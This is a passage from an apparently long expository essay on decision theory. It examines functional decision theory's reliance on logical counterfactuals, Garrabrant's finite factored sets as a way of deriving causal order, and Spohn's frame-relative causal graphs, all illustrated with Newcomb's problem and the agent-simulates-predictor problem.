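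R and OUTPUT are both results of fixed programs, so mathematics determines each of them. An arrow from one to the other needs a further basis, such as an order in which reasoning settles the facts, and FDT has no accepted rule for drawing one. Formal models can use proofs instead of arrows, but the results in the versions of ASP with PA and ZFC depend on each party's axioms and computing power, so they don't provide a general rule either.

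An FDT agent could try averaging over the two logical graphs, as Stern's agent averages over causal graphs. It should then one-box if its probability for the graph on which R changes is above 0.001, the same threshold as for a CDT agent unsure of the causal order. But the CDT agent could in principle find out which causal graph is right by running an experiment, and it is unclear what would settle the question for logical graphs.

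### Supposing that mathematics is different

If a function outputs "two-box" for a certain input, it does so in every possible world. Evaluating one-boxing therefore means supposing that the function outputs "one-box" for that same input, which is mathematically impossible. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to evaluate counterpossibles, and they consider this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

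Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), which includes parts of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, raises three difficulties:

- Mathematicians often suppose a falsehood in order to derive a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, everything follows from them. If FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.
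- The agent presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic while it supposes the falsehood. But elementary arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, so the agent's beliefs no longer obey the laws of probability.
- It is unclear what else should change. If FDT had a different output in one decision problem, would its outputs in other problems stay the same? If not, FDT might recommend an act here because a different act would be useful somewhere else.

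Supposing a different output also means supposing a different past. Schwarz imagines someone who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed. He would rather exist, even miserably, so FDT recommends having children. CDT recommends against it, since nothing he does now can affect whether he was born.

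Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people already reason about mathematical statements that may be impossible. Mathematicians can discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either it or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor would respond to a different output. This reply works best when the agent doesn't yet know the answer. In ASP, the agent has already computed R, so it isn't uncertain about R as mathematicians are about the conjecture.

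They also argue that CDT has the same problem, because it imagines the agent's body acting differently while its decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this. He says that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we imagine a world in which your decision function outputs one-boxing, and that such a world is possible.

He suggests that FDT could use a similar supposition, namely "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act". Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) develops this idea. "If the winner had been born in Peru" could mean that the actual winner was born somewhere else, or that a different person, born in Peru, won. Similarly, "If my decision algorithm recommended one-boxing" could mean that the algorithm I actually use gives a different output, which is impossible, or that I use a different algorithm, which is possible.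 Kocurek thinks FDT needs only the possible reading to give its advice in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus.

The impossible reading is needed only if the agent is certain which algorithm it uses and stays certain while supposing that its output is different. Few people know their own algorithm, but an artificial agent that can read its source code might. The agent in formal versions of ASP can do this, so Kocurek's first reply doesn't help there.

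The possible reading may also lose what distinguished FDT from Salamon's second candidate. If I had used a different algorithm, a predictor who examined me would have found it and made a different prediction. But if an exact duplicate of me evolved independently on another planet, there is no reason to think its algorithm would have been different if mine had been. An FDT agent that wants to cooperate with such a duplicate still seems to need the impossible reading.

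Kocurek, who supports CDT, thinks that even the impossible reading can be made to work. An agent can suppose a mathematical falsehood by temporarily reinterpreting the words that state it. It then assigns probabilities to pairs of a possible world and an interpretation, and these probabilities can obey the usual laws. But there are very many interpretations, and which ones are reasonable depends on context. Kocurek suspects that no single graph of logical dependence works in every case, and suggests building graphs for particular applications or having machines learn which graphs yield the most utility. If he is right, an FDT agent can have useful graphs without a canonical one.

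### Which algorithm is a machine running?

Even with a complete theory of counterpossibles, FDT would need to identify the machines that run the agent's algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that no fact settles this. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign only when the ordinary one would not. The two run the same algorithm if the foreign country uses the minus sign to mark positive numbers, but different algorithms if it uses the sign as we do. He thinks the algorithm a physical process runs therefore depends on how we interpret its inputs and outputs. If so, FDT could recommend one-boxing under one interpretation of the predictor and two-boxing under another.

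The problem of true variables also arises for computations. Just as a set of possible worlds can be divided by many different questions, a machine's physical states can be grouped into inputs and outputs in many different ways. FDT adds a variable for "the output of this algorithm", but someone still has to specify which physical states count as giving that output.

The calculators are an easy case because each answer on one corresponds to exactly one answer on the other. The two interpretations divide the possible results in the same way and only label them differently. Someone who thinks a variable is only the information it carries can treat them as one variable, like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. MacAskill's other example, the US economy, is harder. On most accounts of computation, a physical system can run many algorithms at once, depending on how we map its states to the steps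 of a program. Some process in the economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm under one of these mappings. If we then suppose that the algorithm gives a different output, we also have to suppose that the economy is different, even though the economy is clearly irrelevant to a choice between two boxes.

Some readers who discussed Salamon's post had raised a related worry. One argued that when we see two similar plants, we compare them directly rather than explain the similarity by saying that both are instances of an abstract plant. Likewise, we could compare the processes in two heads without adding an abstract computation that both carry out. This would remove the puzzling variable, but FDT would still need a way to determine which similarities matter.

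The essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) repeats MacAskill's objection, and one reader replied that MacAskill's two calculators do run the same algorithm. The reader's test is whether knowing one calculator's output helps you work out the other's. An agent deciding whether to one-box can assume that its code outputs "one-box" and see what it can infer about the prediction, whatever notation the predictor uses.

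The reader illustrates this with a twin prisoner's dilemma. You are in a red room and run on the programming language C. Your twin is in a blue room and runs on c, an invented language that is C with upper and lower case swapped.

1. Assume that FDT cooperates in your situation, and consider the full sequence of steps by which it reaches that decision.
2. Swap "red" and "blue" throughout. The result is still a correct run of the program, so FDT also cooperates in a blue room when its twin is in a red one.
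3. Translating a program from C to c never changes what it does, so your twin cooperates as well.
4. The same argument shows that if you defect, your twin defects. Mutual cooperation is better, so you cooperate.

This argument requires only a proof that connects the twins' outputs, not a prior fact about whether they "really" run the same algorithm. But the reader admits that the test works only for programs that take enough computation for a shortcut to be noticeable. For example, if you already know what a calculator will display, another calculator's answer can't help you work it out.

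That limit matters in ASP. Before the agent runs the predictor's program, assuming that it will one-box may help it infer the prediction. Afterwards, it already knows that the prediction is "two-box", so it learns nothing new about R from the assumption. If we use this test to decide whether to draw an arrow from OUTPUT to R, the arrow can disappear while the agent is thinking, although neither program has changed. The graph would then depend on what the agent has worked out so far, so it couldn't be the correct graph for everyone.

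### Predictors that only resemble the agent

Many predictors don't run the agent's algorithm. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and English people tend to two-box. On the most natural reading of FDT, this is mere correlation, and the agent should take both boxes. Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's supporters might accept that advice. MacAskill answers that FDT would then lose much of its motivation, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her predictions.

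He also objects that FDT's advice can change abruptly. If a physical condition makes people likely to one-box and also, through a simple mechanism, puts money in the opaque box, FDT treats the case like the smoking lesion and recommends two-boxing. If instead a person looks for the condition, works out what you will do and fills the box accordingly, FDT presumably recommends one-boxing. Many cases lie between these two, with increasingly sophisticated observers, and at some point a tiny change reverses the advice. The reversal is less troubling if the agent can be unsure how far the prediction depends on its algorithm, since its expected payoffs then change gradually. The advice still switches when one option overtakes the other, but this is true of any theory that maximises expected utility.

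The 2026 essay argues that even a good simulation creates difficulties for FDT, because the predictor's program will rarely be exactly the same as the agent's. FDT then depends on what one function would output if a different function had an output that it can't have, and in the essay's view there is no such fact. Replacing this question with "What would I expect the other function to output if I learned that mine one-boxes?" gives an answer but turns FDT into a form of EDT. It would, for example, recommend one-boxing when the predictor merely checks for a gene that is correlated with two-boxing.

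The author also considers counting only correlations with other algorithms. But suppose an algorithm checks whether you have a lesion and, if you do, damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. Your choice is now correlated with an algorithm's output, so under the revised theory you should not smoke, which is the conclusion FDT was meant to avoid.

Another reader accepted that the foundations of logical graphs are unclear but said those of causal graphs are almost as unclear, since Pearl defines causation in terms of intervention, which is itself a causal idea. The comparison is fair for the choice of variables, because Pearl's method also starts from a list that someone has supplied. It is less convincing for the arrows. Once we have chosen the variables for two calculators, we can rewire one and see whether the other's display changes. It won't, so there is no physical arrow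 between them. We can't test for a logical arrow in the same way, because we would have to change the sum of 6288 and 1048.

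## Factored sets: causal order without given variables

FDT adds a variable to an existing list. Garrabrant had come to doubt such lists because of agents that can simulate their predictors, so he tried to do without one. The theory he published in 2021 starts from a set of possible worlds and treats every way of dividing that set as a variable.

Garrabrant thinks that much of the work in Pearl's method, the usual approach, is hidden in the choice of variables. He makes this complaint in MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, the edited transcript of a talk he gave. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), his paper setting out the theory, gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons about the wrong variables. Putting every possible variable into one causal graph doesn't help, because many of them determine one another and cause the same trouble as exact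 copies. Garrabrant therefore replaced the graph with a different structure, the factored set.

### Factors and histories

A factorisation of a set of worlds is a set of questions, called factors. Each factor must have more than one possible answer, and each way of choosing one answer per factor must pick out exactly one world. The number of worlds is therefore the product of the numbers of answers to the factors, much as a whole number is the product of its factors. A factored set is a set of worlds together with a factorisation of it.

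Newcomb's problem has four possible worlds. Let ACT be the question of what the agent takes, BOX whether the opaque box is full, and RIGHT whether the prediction was right. ACT and BOX form a factorisation, since each pair of answers picks out exactly one world. ACT and RIGHT form another, and BOX and RIGHT form a third. The fourth factorisation has a single factor with four answers, "Which world is it?" ACT, BOX and RIGHT together are not a factorisation, because there is no world where the agent one-boxes, the box is full and the prediction was wrong.

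The number of factorisations grows quickly, from 1,681 for a set of eight worlds to 13,638,241 for a set of twelve. However, a set with a prime number of worlds has only one factorisation, which has a single factor.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle it. Garrabrant defines two relations from histories:

- X and Y are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
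- X is before Y if every factor in X's history is also in Y's. X is strictly before Y if Y's history also has at least one more factor.

The talk illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. If the factors are the starting states of the cells, a cell's state after one step has a history of nine factors. Its state after two steps has a history of 25, including those nine, so the state after one step is strictly before the state after two. If two cells are far enough apart, their histories have no starting cells in common, so their states are orthogonal.

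Garrabrant also proves that time can be defined without histories. X is before Y exactly when every variable orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. In this theory, the order of events is therefore determined by which variables are independent of each other.

The order depends on the factorisation, as the four worlds of Newcomb's problem show:

| Factors | Order |
|---|---|
| ACT and BOX | ACT and BOX are both strictly before RIGHT |
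| ACT and RIGHT | ACT and RIGHT are both strictly before BOX |
| BOX and RIGHT | BOX and RIGHT are both strictly before ACT |
| "Which world is it?" | All three have the same history, so none is strictly before another |

The worlds alone don't settle whether the act comes before the contents of the box. To choose among factorisations, Garrabrant uses probabilities.

### The fundamental theorem

A probability distribution fits a factored set if it makes the factors independent, so that the probability of each world is the product of the probabilities of its answers. Two orthogonal variables depend on separate factors, so every distribution that fits makes them independent.

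Garrabrant extends this to independence given some further information, which takes more care. Suppose we toss two coins and learn that they match. The coins were independent before we learned this, but now seeing one tells us how the other landed. The conditional history of X given an event E is the smallest set of factors that meets two conditions:

1. Among the worlds in E, the answers to these factors settle X.
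2. Learning E doesn't tie these factors to the others. If we take the answers to these factors from one world in E and the remaining answers from another world in E, the combined world must also be in E.

For the coins, E contains heads-heads and tails-tails. The first coin alone meets the first condition for the question "How did the first coin land?" but fails the second, because combining heads from one world with tails from the other gives heads-tails, which isn't in E. The conditional history therefore contains both coins. The question about the second coin has the same conditional history, so the two histories overlap.

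X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for every answer to Z, their conditional histories have no factor in common. The fundamental theorem states that this is true if and only if every distribution that fits the factored set satisfies

P(x and z) · P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) · P(z)

for all answers x, y and z. Pearl's graphs have a similar theorem, based on a rule called d-separation for reading independence off the arrows. That rule applies only to the variables someone has put in the graph, while Garrabrant's theorem covers every variable that can be defined on the worlds.

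His proof turns events into polynomials. For the two coins, write h₁ and t₁ for heads and tails on the first, and h₂ and t₂ for the second. The event that the first coin lands heads becomes h₁h₂ + h₁t₂, which equals h₁(h₂ + t₂), with one part for each coin. The event that the coins match becomes h₁h₂ + t₁t₂, which can't be factored this way. Polynomials factor into irreducible polynomials in only one way, as whole numbers do into primes, and these irreducible parts show which factors of the set an event ties together. If X and Y are independent given Z under every distribution that fits the factored set, an equation between such polynomials holds for all positive values of the letters, so it must be an identity. Unique factorisation then implies that the conditional histories of X and Y don't overlap.

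### Finding the order of two bits

Suppose we record two bits many times and get these frequencies:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 1% | 9% |
| X = 1 | 81% | 9% |

X is 0 in 10% of cases and Y is 0 in 82%. If they were independent, both would be 0 in 8.2% of cases, but this happens in only 1%, so they are dependent. A graph containing only X and Y can't tell us which comes first, because an arrow in either direction can reproduce the table:

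- With an arrow from X to Y, X is 0 with probability 10%. Y is then 0 with probability 10% if X is 0 and 90% if X is 1.
- With an arrow from Y to X, Y is 0 with probability 82%. X is then 0 with probability 1/82 if Y is 0 and 1/2 if Y is 1.

A hidden common cause could also produce the table.

Garrabrant suggests considering a third variable, Z = X XOR Y, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. The bits match in 1% + 9% = 10% of cases. X is also 0 in 10% of cases, and both happen together in 1%, which is exactly 10% × 10%, so X and Z are independent. Y and Z are not independent, because Y is 0 in 82% of cases, and Y being 0 and the bits matching happen together in 1% of cases rather than 82% × 10% = 8.2%.

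If we take the independence of X and Z as a sign that they are orthogonal, we can prove that X comes before Y:

1. The histories of X and Z have no factor in common. Z's history isn't empty, because Z can be either 0 or 1.
2. Y and Z together settle X, so every factor in X's history is in Y's history or Z's. None of them is in Z's, so all of them are in Y's. X is therefore before Y.
3. X and Y together settle Z, so every factor in Z's history is in X's history or Y's. None of them is in X's, so Y's history contains all of them too.
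4. Y's history therefore contains at least one factor that X's lacks, and X is strictly before Y.

The proof doesn't assume that X and Z are the factors. Garrabrant allows for differences between worlds that don't show up in the data. Each of his models consists of a factored set and a function that maps each world in the set to an observed one. He infers an order only if it holds in every model with the right pattern of independence and dependence.

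The inference works in only one direction. Suppose X is whether someone has a car on Monday and Y is whether they have one on Tuesday. If people without cars are more likely to get one than people with cars are to lose theirs, X isn't independent of X XOR Y, so the proof doesn't apply, even though Monday comes before Tuesday.

A graph could also represent the result if someone thought of adding Z, with arrows from X and Z to Y. Garrabrant's method doesn't rely on anyone thinking of it, because X XOR Y is already a variable. He adds that Pearl's method can sometimes infer an order that factored sets can't, but only because it assumes more about the variables.

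One reader tested the claim by writing a program that chose Y first, then set X to 0 with probability 1/82 if Y was 0 and 1/2 if Y was 1. It produced the same table, although Y plainly caused X. The reply was that X and Z are independent in such a program only if it uses exactly the right probabilities. If X were 0 in 90% of the cases where Y is 1, rather than half, X would be 0 in 17.2% of all cases and the bits would match in 2.8%. Independence would require both to happen in about 0.5% of cases, but both would still happen in 1%. If a program instead chooses X and Z separately and computes Y from them, X and Z are independent whatever probabilities it uses.

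The inference assumes that an independence we observe comes from the structure of the process and not from finely balanced numbers. Pearl's method makes a similar assumption, but another reader doubted that the usual justification carries over to a variable constructed from the other two. The table therefore supports "X before Y" only for someone who already has reason to think that finely balanced numbers are unlikely.

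### The same table as a Newcomb problem

The two-bit table also describes a Newcomb problem. Let X = 1 mean one-boxing and Y = 0 mean that the opaque box is full. Then 90% of people one-box, and the predictor is right 90% of the time for both one-boxers (81 out of 90) and two-boxers (9 out of 10). Z is 1 when the prediction is right. The independence of X and Z is Neal's condition that the predictor be equally accurate for both choices, and by the proof, the act then comes before the contents of the box.

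Suppose that everyone in Newcomb's problem acts on a fixed disposition, and that the predictor reads it correctly 90% of the time. DISPOSITION and READING ERROR can serve as the factors. The act depends only on the disposition, while the contents of the box depend on both factors. The act is therefore strictly before the contents in Garrabrant's sense, which means that it depends on only some of the factors that the contents depend on, even though the predictor fills the box before the person acts.

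If people sometimes act against their disposition, the model needs another factor, SLIP. The act's history is then DISPOSITION and SLIP, and the contents' history is DISPOSITION and READING ERROR, so neither the act nor the contents is before the other. The predictor could still be equally accurate for both choices, but only if the probabilities happened to balance.

A causal decision theorist will prefer this second model, because someone could push the agent's hand without changing the contents of the box. The frequencies don't rule that model out. Neal stipulates in his version of the problem that the predictor is equally accurate for both choices, to avoid distractions, so the independence is weak evidence about the structure of the process.

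### Coarse and fine versions in one order

If a fine variable determines a coarse one, the coarse variable never comes later than the fine one. Any set of factors that determines the fine variable also determines the coarse one, so the coarse variable's history is a subset of the fine variable's. This fits Garrabrant's plan to place an abstract version of the act before the prediction and the full act after it.

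The following small model of agent simulates predictor (ASP) is an illustration that doesn't come from Garrabrant's papers. It has three factors with two answers each, giving eight worlds:

- RULE is whether the agent's program always one-boxes or always two-boxes.
- ERROR is whether the predictor's program contains a mistake that reverses its output.
- DETAIL is which of two equally good methods the agent's program uses for its calculations.

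The agent runs the predictor's program, including any mistake in it, and then acts as RULE dictates.

| Variable | Number of answers | History |
|---|---|---|
| C, what the agent takes | 2 | RULE |
| PREDICTION | 2 | RULE, ERROR |
| F, the complete run of the agent's program | 8 | RULE, ERROR, DETAIL |

C is strictly before PREDICTION, and PREDICTION is strictly before F. F settles C, but this no longer creates a loop, because in a factored set a variable computed from F doesn't have to be later than F. The copy C′, which Garrabrant imagined computing from F, divides the worlds exactly as C does, so it is the same variable with the same history, and we don't have to decide which copy is earlier. This doesn't prove that variable realism is false, because the theory defines a variable as a partition and so can't represent two exact copies with different causes.

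RULE has much the same role as OUTPUT in FDT's graph, and someone still had to choose it. PREDICTION, ERROR and DETAIL also factorise the eight worlds, because the prediction and the error together determine what the agent takes. On that factorisation PREDICTION is strictly before C, as in physical time. Probabilities can favour one factorisation over the other. Suppose 90% of agents one-box and 10% of predictors contain the mistake, whichever kind of agent they face. Then ERROR is independent of C but not of PREDICTION. The two-bit table had the same pattern, which here favours the factorisation with RULE.

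The strict order also depends on the coarse variable having a smaller history. The total of ten dice is coarser than the list of ten results, but both depend on every die, so they have the same history and neither is strictly first. If ERROR and DETAIL could each change what the agent takes, and the prediction also depended on all three factors, all three variables in the table would have the same history. There would still be no loop, but the theory would no longer put the act first.

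The same thing happens if the predictor never makes mistakes. PREDICTION and C are the same partition without ERROR, so neither is strictly before the other. In formal versions of ASP, the predictor is exactly right about the agent, so the factored set treats the prediction and the choice as one variable, which removes the conflict between the two orders.

Garrabrant discusses untangling causal loops in a section he describes as much more speculative than the rest of the paper. He says only that factored sets "possibly" provide the tools for it.

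### When an agent may take a fact as given

An agent that has seen that a box is full normally decides on the assumption that it is full. Garrabrant uses factored sets to define when this is safe. Let A be the agent's choice, E an event, and W a description of everything the agent cares about. A observes E with respect to W if:

1. A is orthogonal to whether E happens.
2. A is orthogonal to W given that E doesn't happen.

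Under these conditions, the agent's choice can't affect whether E happens, and if E doesn't happen, the choice makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. The agent can therefore choose as if E were certain, even in worlds where E doesn't happen.

Suppose an agent sees a coin land and then raises its left or right hand. The agent can choose a separate response to each result, so the factors are the coin, the response to heads and the response to tails. The response to heads observes heads, because it is orthogonal to the coin and has no effect on which hand goes up after tails. If the agent's choice A were just "left or right", it would not observe heads, because the choice of hand also matters after tails. Garrabrant says that an agent observes a whole variable if its choice is orthogonal to the variable and splits into parts like the response to heads, one for each value of the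 variable.

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see the million, but Garrabrant points out that it doesn't observe the million in this sense. The first condition fails because whether the box is full depends on what the agent would do on seeing it full. (Another problem, counterfactual mugging, fails the second condition.) This supports the updateless approach of choosing a whole policy. In the small model of ASP, the first condition also fails for the prediction, because RULE is in the histories of both the prediction and the act. The definition gives the same result whether an agent looks into the box or computes what is inside.

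However, orthogonality is stricter than having no effect. In the smoking lesion case, the lesion influences the choice to smoke, so the two share a factor. A smoker who had seen the lesion on a scan would fail the first condition, although smoking doesn't cause lesions. Causal decision theorists and defenders of FDT both think she should take the lesion as given. To agree with them, we would have to use A for something narrower than the act, such as the part of her decision that the lesion doesn't influence.

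Garrabrant also offers a counterpart to intervention. His "chimera function" builds a world by taking the answers to some factors from one world and the rest from another. Changing a variable this way has a clear meaning if the variable's answer reveals the answers to all the factors in its history. He calls such variables counterfactable.

With ACT and RIGHT as the factors of Newcomb's problem, ACT is counterfactable. If we change the act and leave RIGHT alone, the contents of the box change too. BOX isn't counterfactable. If the agent has one-boxed and the prediction was wrong, the box is empty, and we could fill it either by making the prediction right or by having the agent two-box and leaving the prediction wrong. The question "What if the box had been full?" therefore has no definite meaning until we say which change we mean.

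### Cartesian frames and factored space models

Factored sets grew partly out of an earlier theory that Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild present in *Cartesian Frames* (2021). A Cartesian frame divides the world into an agent and its environment. We can picture it as a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each state of the environment, and a possible world in each cell. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) uses these frames because they separate the agent from its environment while still treating it as part of the world.

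The payoff table for Newcomb's problem has this form, with acts as rows and the contents of the box as columns. A factored set with two factors, together with a function from its worlds to the worlds we want to describe, is in effect a Cartesian frame that doesn't record which factor is the agent. Garrabrant thinks factored sets keep many benefits of Cartesian frames and add a meaningful notion of time, which the frames mostly lack.

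The later version of the theory appears in Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues' *Factored space models* (2024). They call orthogonality "structural independence" and time "structural time", and they present the set of worlds as a grid with one axis for each factor. They also give a shorter proof of the main theorem and strengthen it to show that if X and Y are independent given Z throughout even a small region of the distributions that fit the factorization, they are independent given Z under all of them.

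Much of the 2024 paper compares factored spaces with causal graphs. Suppose that Y is the average of many measurements X, and Z is Y plus random noise. Z depends on X and Y, but once we know either one, we learn nothing more about Z from the other. A factored space can represent exactly this pattern, but no causal graph can do so using d-separation, for the same reason that graphs have trouble with exact copies.

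Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to turn any causal graph of finitely many discrete variables into a factored space. For each variable and each combination of its parents' values, they add a factor for the value the variable would take in that case. If X and Y each take the value 0 or 1, a graph with an arrow from X to Y gives three factors: the value of X, the value Y would take if X were 0, and the value Y would take if X were 1. One variable is an ancestor of another in the graph exactly when it is strictly before the other in the factored space.

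This conversion makes it easier to see that the two-bit argument depends on ruling out coincidental independence. The graph with an arrow from Y to X also becomes a factored space, which fits the table of frequencies exactly and has Y strictly before X. The only reason to reject it is that the independence of X and X XOR Y would then be a coincidence.

The usual graph of Newcomb's problem can also be converted into a factored space. The act and the contents of the box share the factor for PREDISPOSITION, and each has further factors of its own, so neither is before the other. Someone who accepts factored spaces can therefore keep the causal decision theorist's graph, but they need to treat the predictor's equal accuracy for both choices as a coincidence or as a stipulation of the thought experiment.

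### Is anything still canonical?

Garrabrant no longer needs the variables to be given, but he does need a factorisation. Its factors are privileged variables because they are independent of one another and every other variable depends on them. In his talk, he compares the distinction between factors and other variables to the one between colours like blue and green and an artificial pair that combines colour with another property. He suggests the theory can identify which concepts are more basic.

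The data don't always identify a single factorisation. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, every distribution has a model with one factor and may have many others. In the two-bit case, requiring the model to reproduce all the independences rules out the single-factor model, but several models remain. X might come from one hidden coin toss, or it might be 0 only when two hidden coins both land heads. These models have different factors, but X is before Y in each of them.

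This suggests that two of the claims in the thesis that decision theory needs one true model can be separated. There may be a correct causal order, consisting of whatever all the acceptable models agree on, even if no set of variables is uniquely correct. This order can be incomplete, and the theory gives no answer where the models disagree. A realist could reply that the bit did come from either one coin or two, and that the data just don't show which.

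The order also depends on the assumption about coincidences. If exactly half of the people in the Newcomb problem one-boxed and the predictor was right about 90% of each group, RIGHT would be independent of both the act and the contents of the box. The proof would then put the act and the contents each strictly before the other, so no factored set can match these independences. If 51% of people one-boxed, RIGHT would no longer be independent of the contents, and the proof would only put the act before the contents.

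Independence of this kind isn't always rare or accidental. Someone who encrypts a message by combining it with a string of random bits wants the result to be independent of the message, even though it is computed from the message. By the structural definition, the encrypted text correctly counts as dependent on the message, but a person who inferred structure from the frequencies alone would miss that dependence. Two fair coins raise the same difficulty, since each is independent of whether they match. In the 2021 paper, Garrabrant says this is a major obstacle to inferring a causal order among mathematical statements from the probabilities an agent assigns to them. FDT would need such an order to draw its logical arrows.

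The main results also cover only finite sets of worlds. In an endless series of coin tosses, changing any one toss never changes the answer to "Does the coin land heads only finitely many times?" If we define the question's history as the tosses that every sufficient set includes, the history is therefore empty, and the question is orthogonal to itself even though it has two possible answers. Garrabrant considers three ways to extend the definitions and favours one, but hasn't settled the matter. Even in the finite case, he doesn't know whether a program could always determine if a given order follows from a given list of independences.

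Factored sets also don't come with a rule for choosing acts. In the factored space built from the usual graph of Newcomb's problem, one factor is the agent's predisposition, and two others are what she would do given each predisposition. We can evaluate one-boxing by setting both of those to "one-box" and leaving the predisposition unchanged. This is Pearl's intervention on the act, and it favours two-boxing because it doesn't change the contents of the box. Or we can suppose that her predisposition was different, in which case the prediction probably changes too, and one-boxing does better. Salamon asked which variable an agent should set, and the same question arises here about factors, but we can't settle it from the factorisation or the order it produces.

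## Causal structure relative to a frame or an agent

Some philosophers keep causal reasoning but deny that any one causal model is privileged. They hold that causal structure is relative to a chosen list of variables, to the standpoint of an agent, or to the questions a model is used to answer. On these views, decision theory doesn't need a privileged causal model. But their defenders have to explain why an agent can't choose whichever model favours the act it wants to perform.

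### Causes relative to a list of variables

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, calls a finite set of variables a frame. Each variable concerns a particular time, such as someone's income in 2007 rather than income in general, so the variables are ordered in time. Spohn defines the direct causes of Y as the smallest set of earlier variables in the frame conditional on which Y is probabilistically independent of the other earlier ones. The probabilities can be a person's degrees of belief, in which case the resulting causal graph describes what that person believes about causes.

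Other writers use a similar condition to help infer causes, and they apply it to frames that include every common cause. Spohn uses it as a definition, so it applies to any frame. One variable can therefore be a direct cause of another in a small frame but not in a larger one. Spohn says we could be sure of removing this relativity only in a universal frame containing every variable, which he calls "entirely unmanageable, presumably even fictitious". That frame is the closest thing in his theory to a canonical causal model.

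Frames still constrain one another. Spohn proves what happens to a graph when we remove one variable, C. Every arrow between the remaining variables stays. A new arrow from A to a later variable B appears in three cases:

- A causes C, and C causes B.
- C causes both A and B.
- A and C both cause some variable D that is earlier than B, and C also causes B. (Learning D then connects A with C, just as learning that two coins match connects the coins.)

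Suppose falling air pressure moves a barometer and later brings a storm. If we leave air pressure out of the frame, the graph has an arrow from the barometer to the storm. Someone using a small frame should therefore expect some arrows to be replaced by chains or common causes in a larger frame. But if the small graph has no arrow between two variables, the larger graph has none either, unless a dependence happens not to show up in the probabilities.

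### The decision as a variable

Spohn's decision graphs have variables for the agent's acts and for other occurrences. The act variables have no parents, because an agent choosing an act doesn't rely on a probability that she will perform it. In his usual graph of Newcomb's problem, ACT and PREDICTION each have an arrow to PAYOFF but no arrow connects them, so CDT recommends two-boxing. Spohn defended two-boxing for decades, but he now thinks it is "self-pitying" to complain that the predictor rewards irrationality.

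The usual graph leaves out the decision itself. Spohn's reflexive decision graphs add a variable for it, DECISION, which stands for the agent's whole state of beliefs and desires as she settles on an intention. Each act's only parent is a decision, but decisions can have other effects too. For example, a person's face may reveal what she intends to do.

Spohn develops the idea using Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and if you have it, you get the money whether or not you drink. At noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't sincerely intend to.

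If you decide at noon, your decision can't affect the scan, so you should refuse to drink. If you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the scan result and the act, so you should decide to drink, because the money outweighs the illness. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so at noon you drink without deciding again.

He treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If the decision comes early enough to influence the predictor, DECISION has arrows to both ACT and PREDICTION. Deciding to one-box makes a full box likely, and every arrow points forward in time. Spohn also explains what happens when we remove DECISION from this graph:

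1. ACT and PREDICTION are correlated, so they need an arrow between them. The prediction is earlier, so the ordinary rule draws the arrow from PREDICTION to ACT.
2. Setting ACT would delete this arrow and lose the information that the decision affects both variables.
3. Spohn therefore draws the arrow from ACT to PREDICTION, against the order of time, so that it survives.
4. CDT then recommends one-boxing on the smaller graph too.

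The reversed arrow stands for a common cause omitted from the smaller graph, not for backward causation. If a side effect of the decision came after the act, the graph would keep an arrow from the act to the side effect. Spohn sees no reason why timing should matter, so he draws the arrow the same way when the side effect comes first. But we could also treat the two cases alike by dropping both arrows. If deciding to confess makes someone blush after she speaks, forcing her to say the words wouldn't make her blush. The reversed arrow is useful only if the agent is choosing her decision and not just her movements. This is again Salamon's question of which variable an agent should set.

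Spohn doesn't draw such an arrow for every correlation. He agrees with CDT that you should smoke if a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In another version, the desire itself causes cancer, independently of smoking. Spohn thinks a rational person who knew this wouldn't have the desire and so wouldn't smoke.

In 1982 Ellery Eells gave a different graph of Newcomb's problem, in which an unknown factor causes both the prediction and the decision. An agent who knows her own state of mind learns nothing more about that factor from her act, so she should take both boxes. Eells and Spohn disagree about whether the predictor responds to the decision or to something that causes it, and each graph could be right for a different predictor.

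People in Newcomb's problem may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them, which is a difficulty for Spohn. He answers that you may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberation reveals this commitment, much as you believed there were no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. A causal decision theorist can deny that someone still making up her mind has any such commitment.

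The timing also matters in agent simulates predictor (ASP). An agent committed to one-boxing before the prediction would take one box whatever its simulation showed, and a predictor that understood this would fill the box. If an agent runs the simulation before deciding, its decision comes after the prediction and can't cause it, so on Spohn's approach it should take both boxes. The two agents need different graphs, and neither graph has a loop.

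### Causes relative to a deliberating agent

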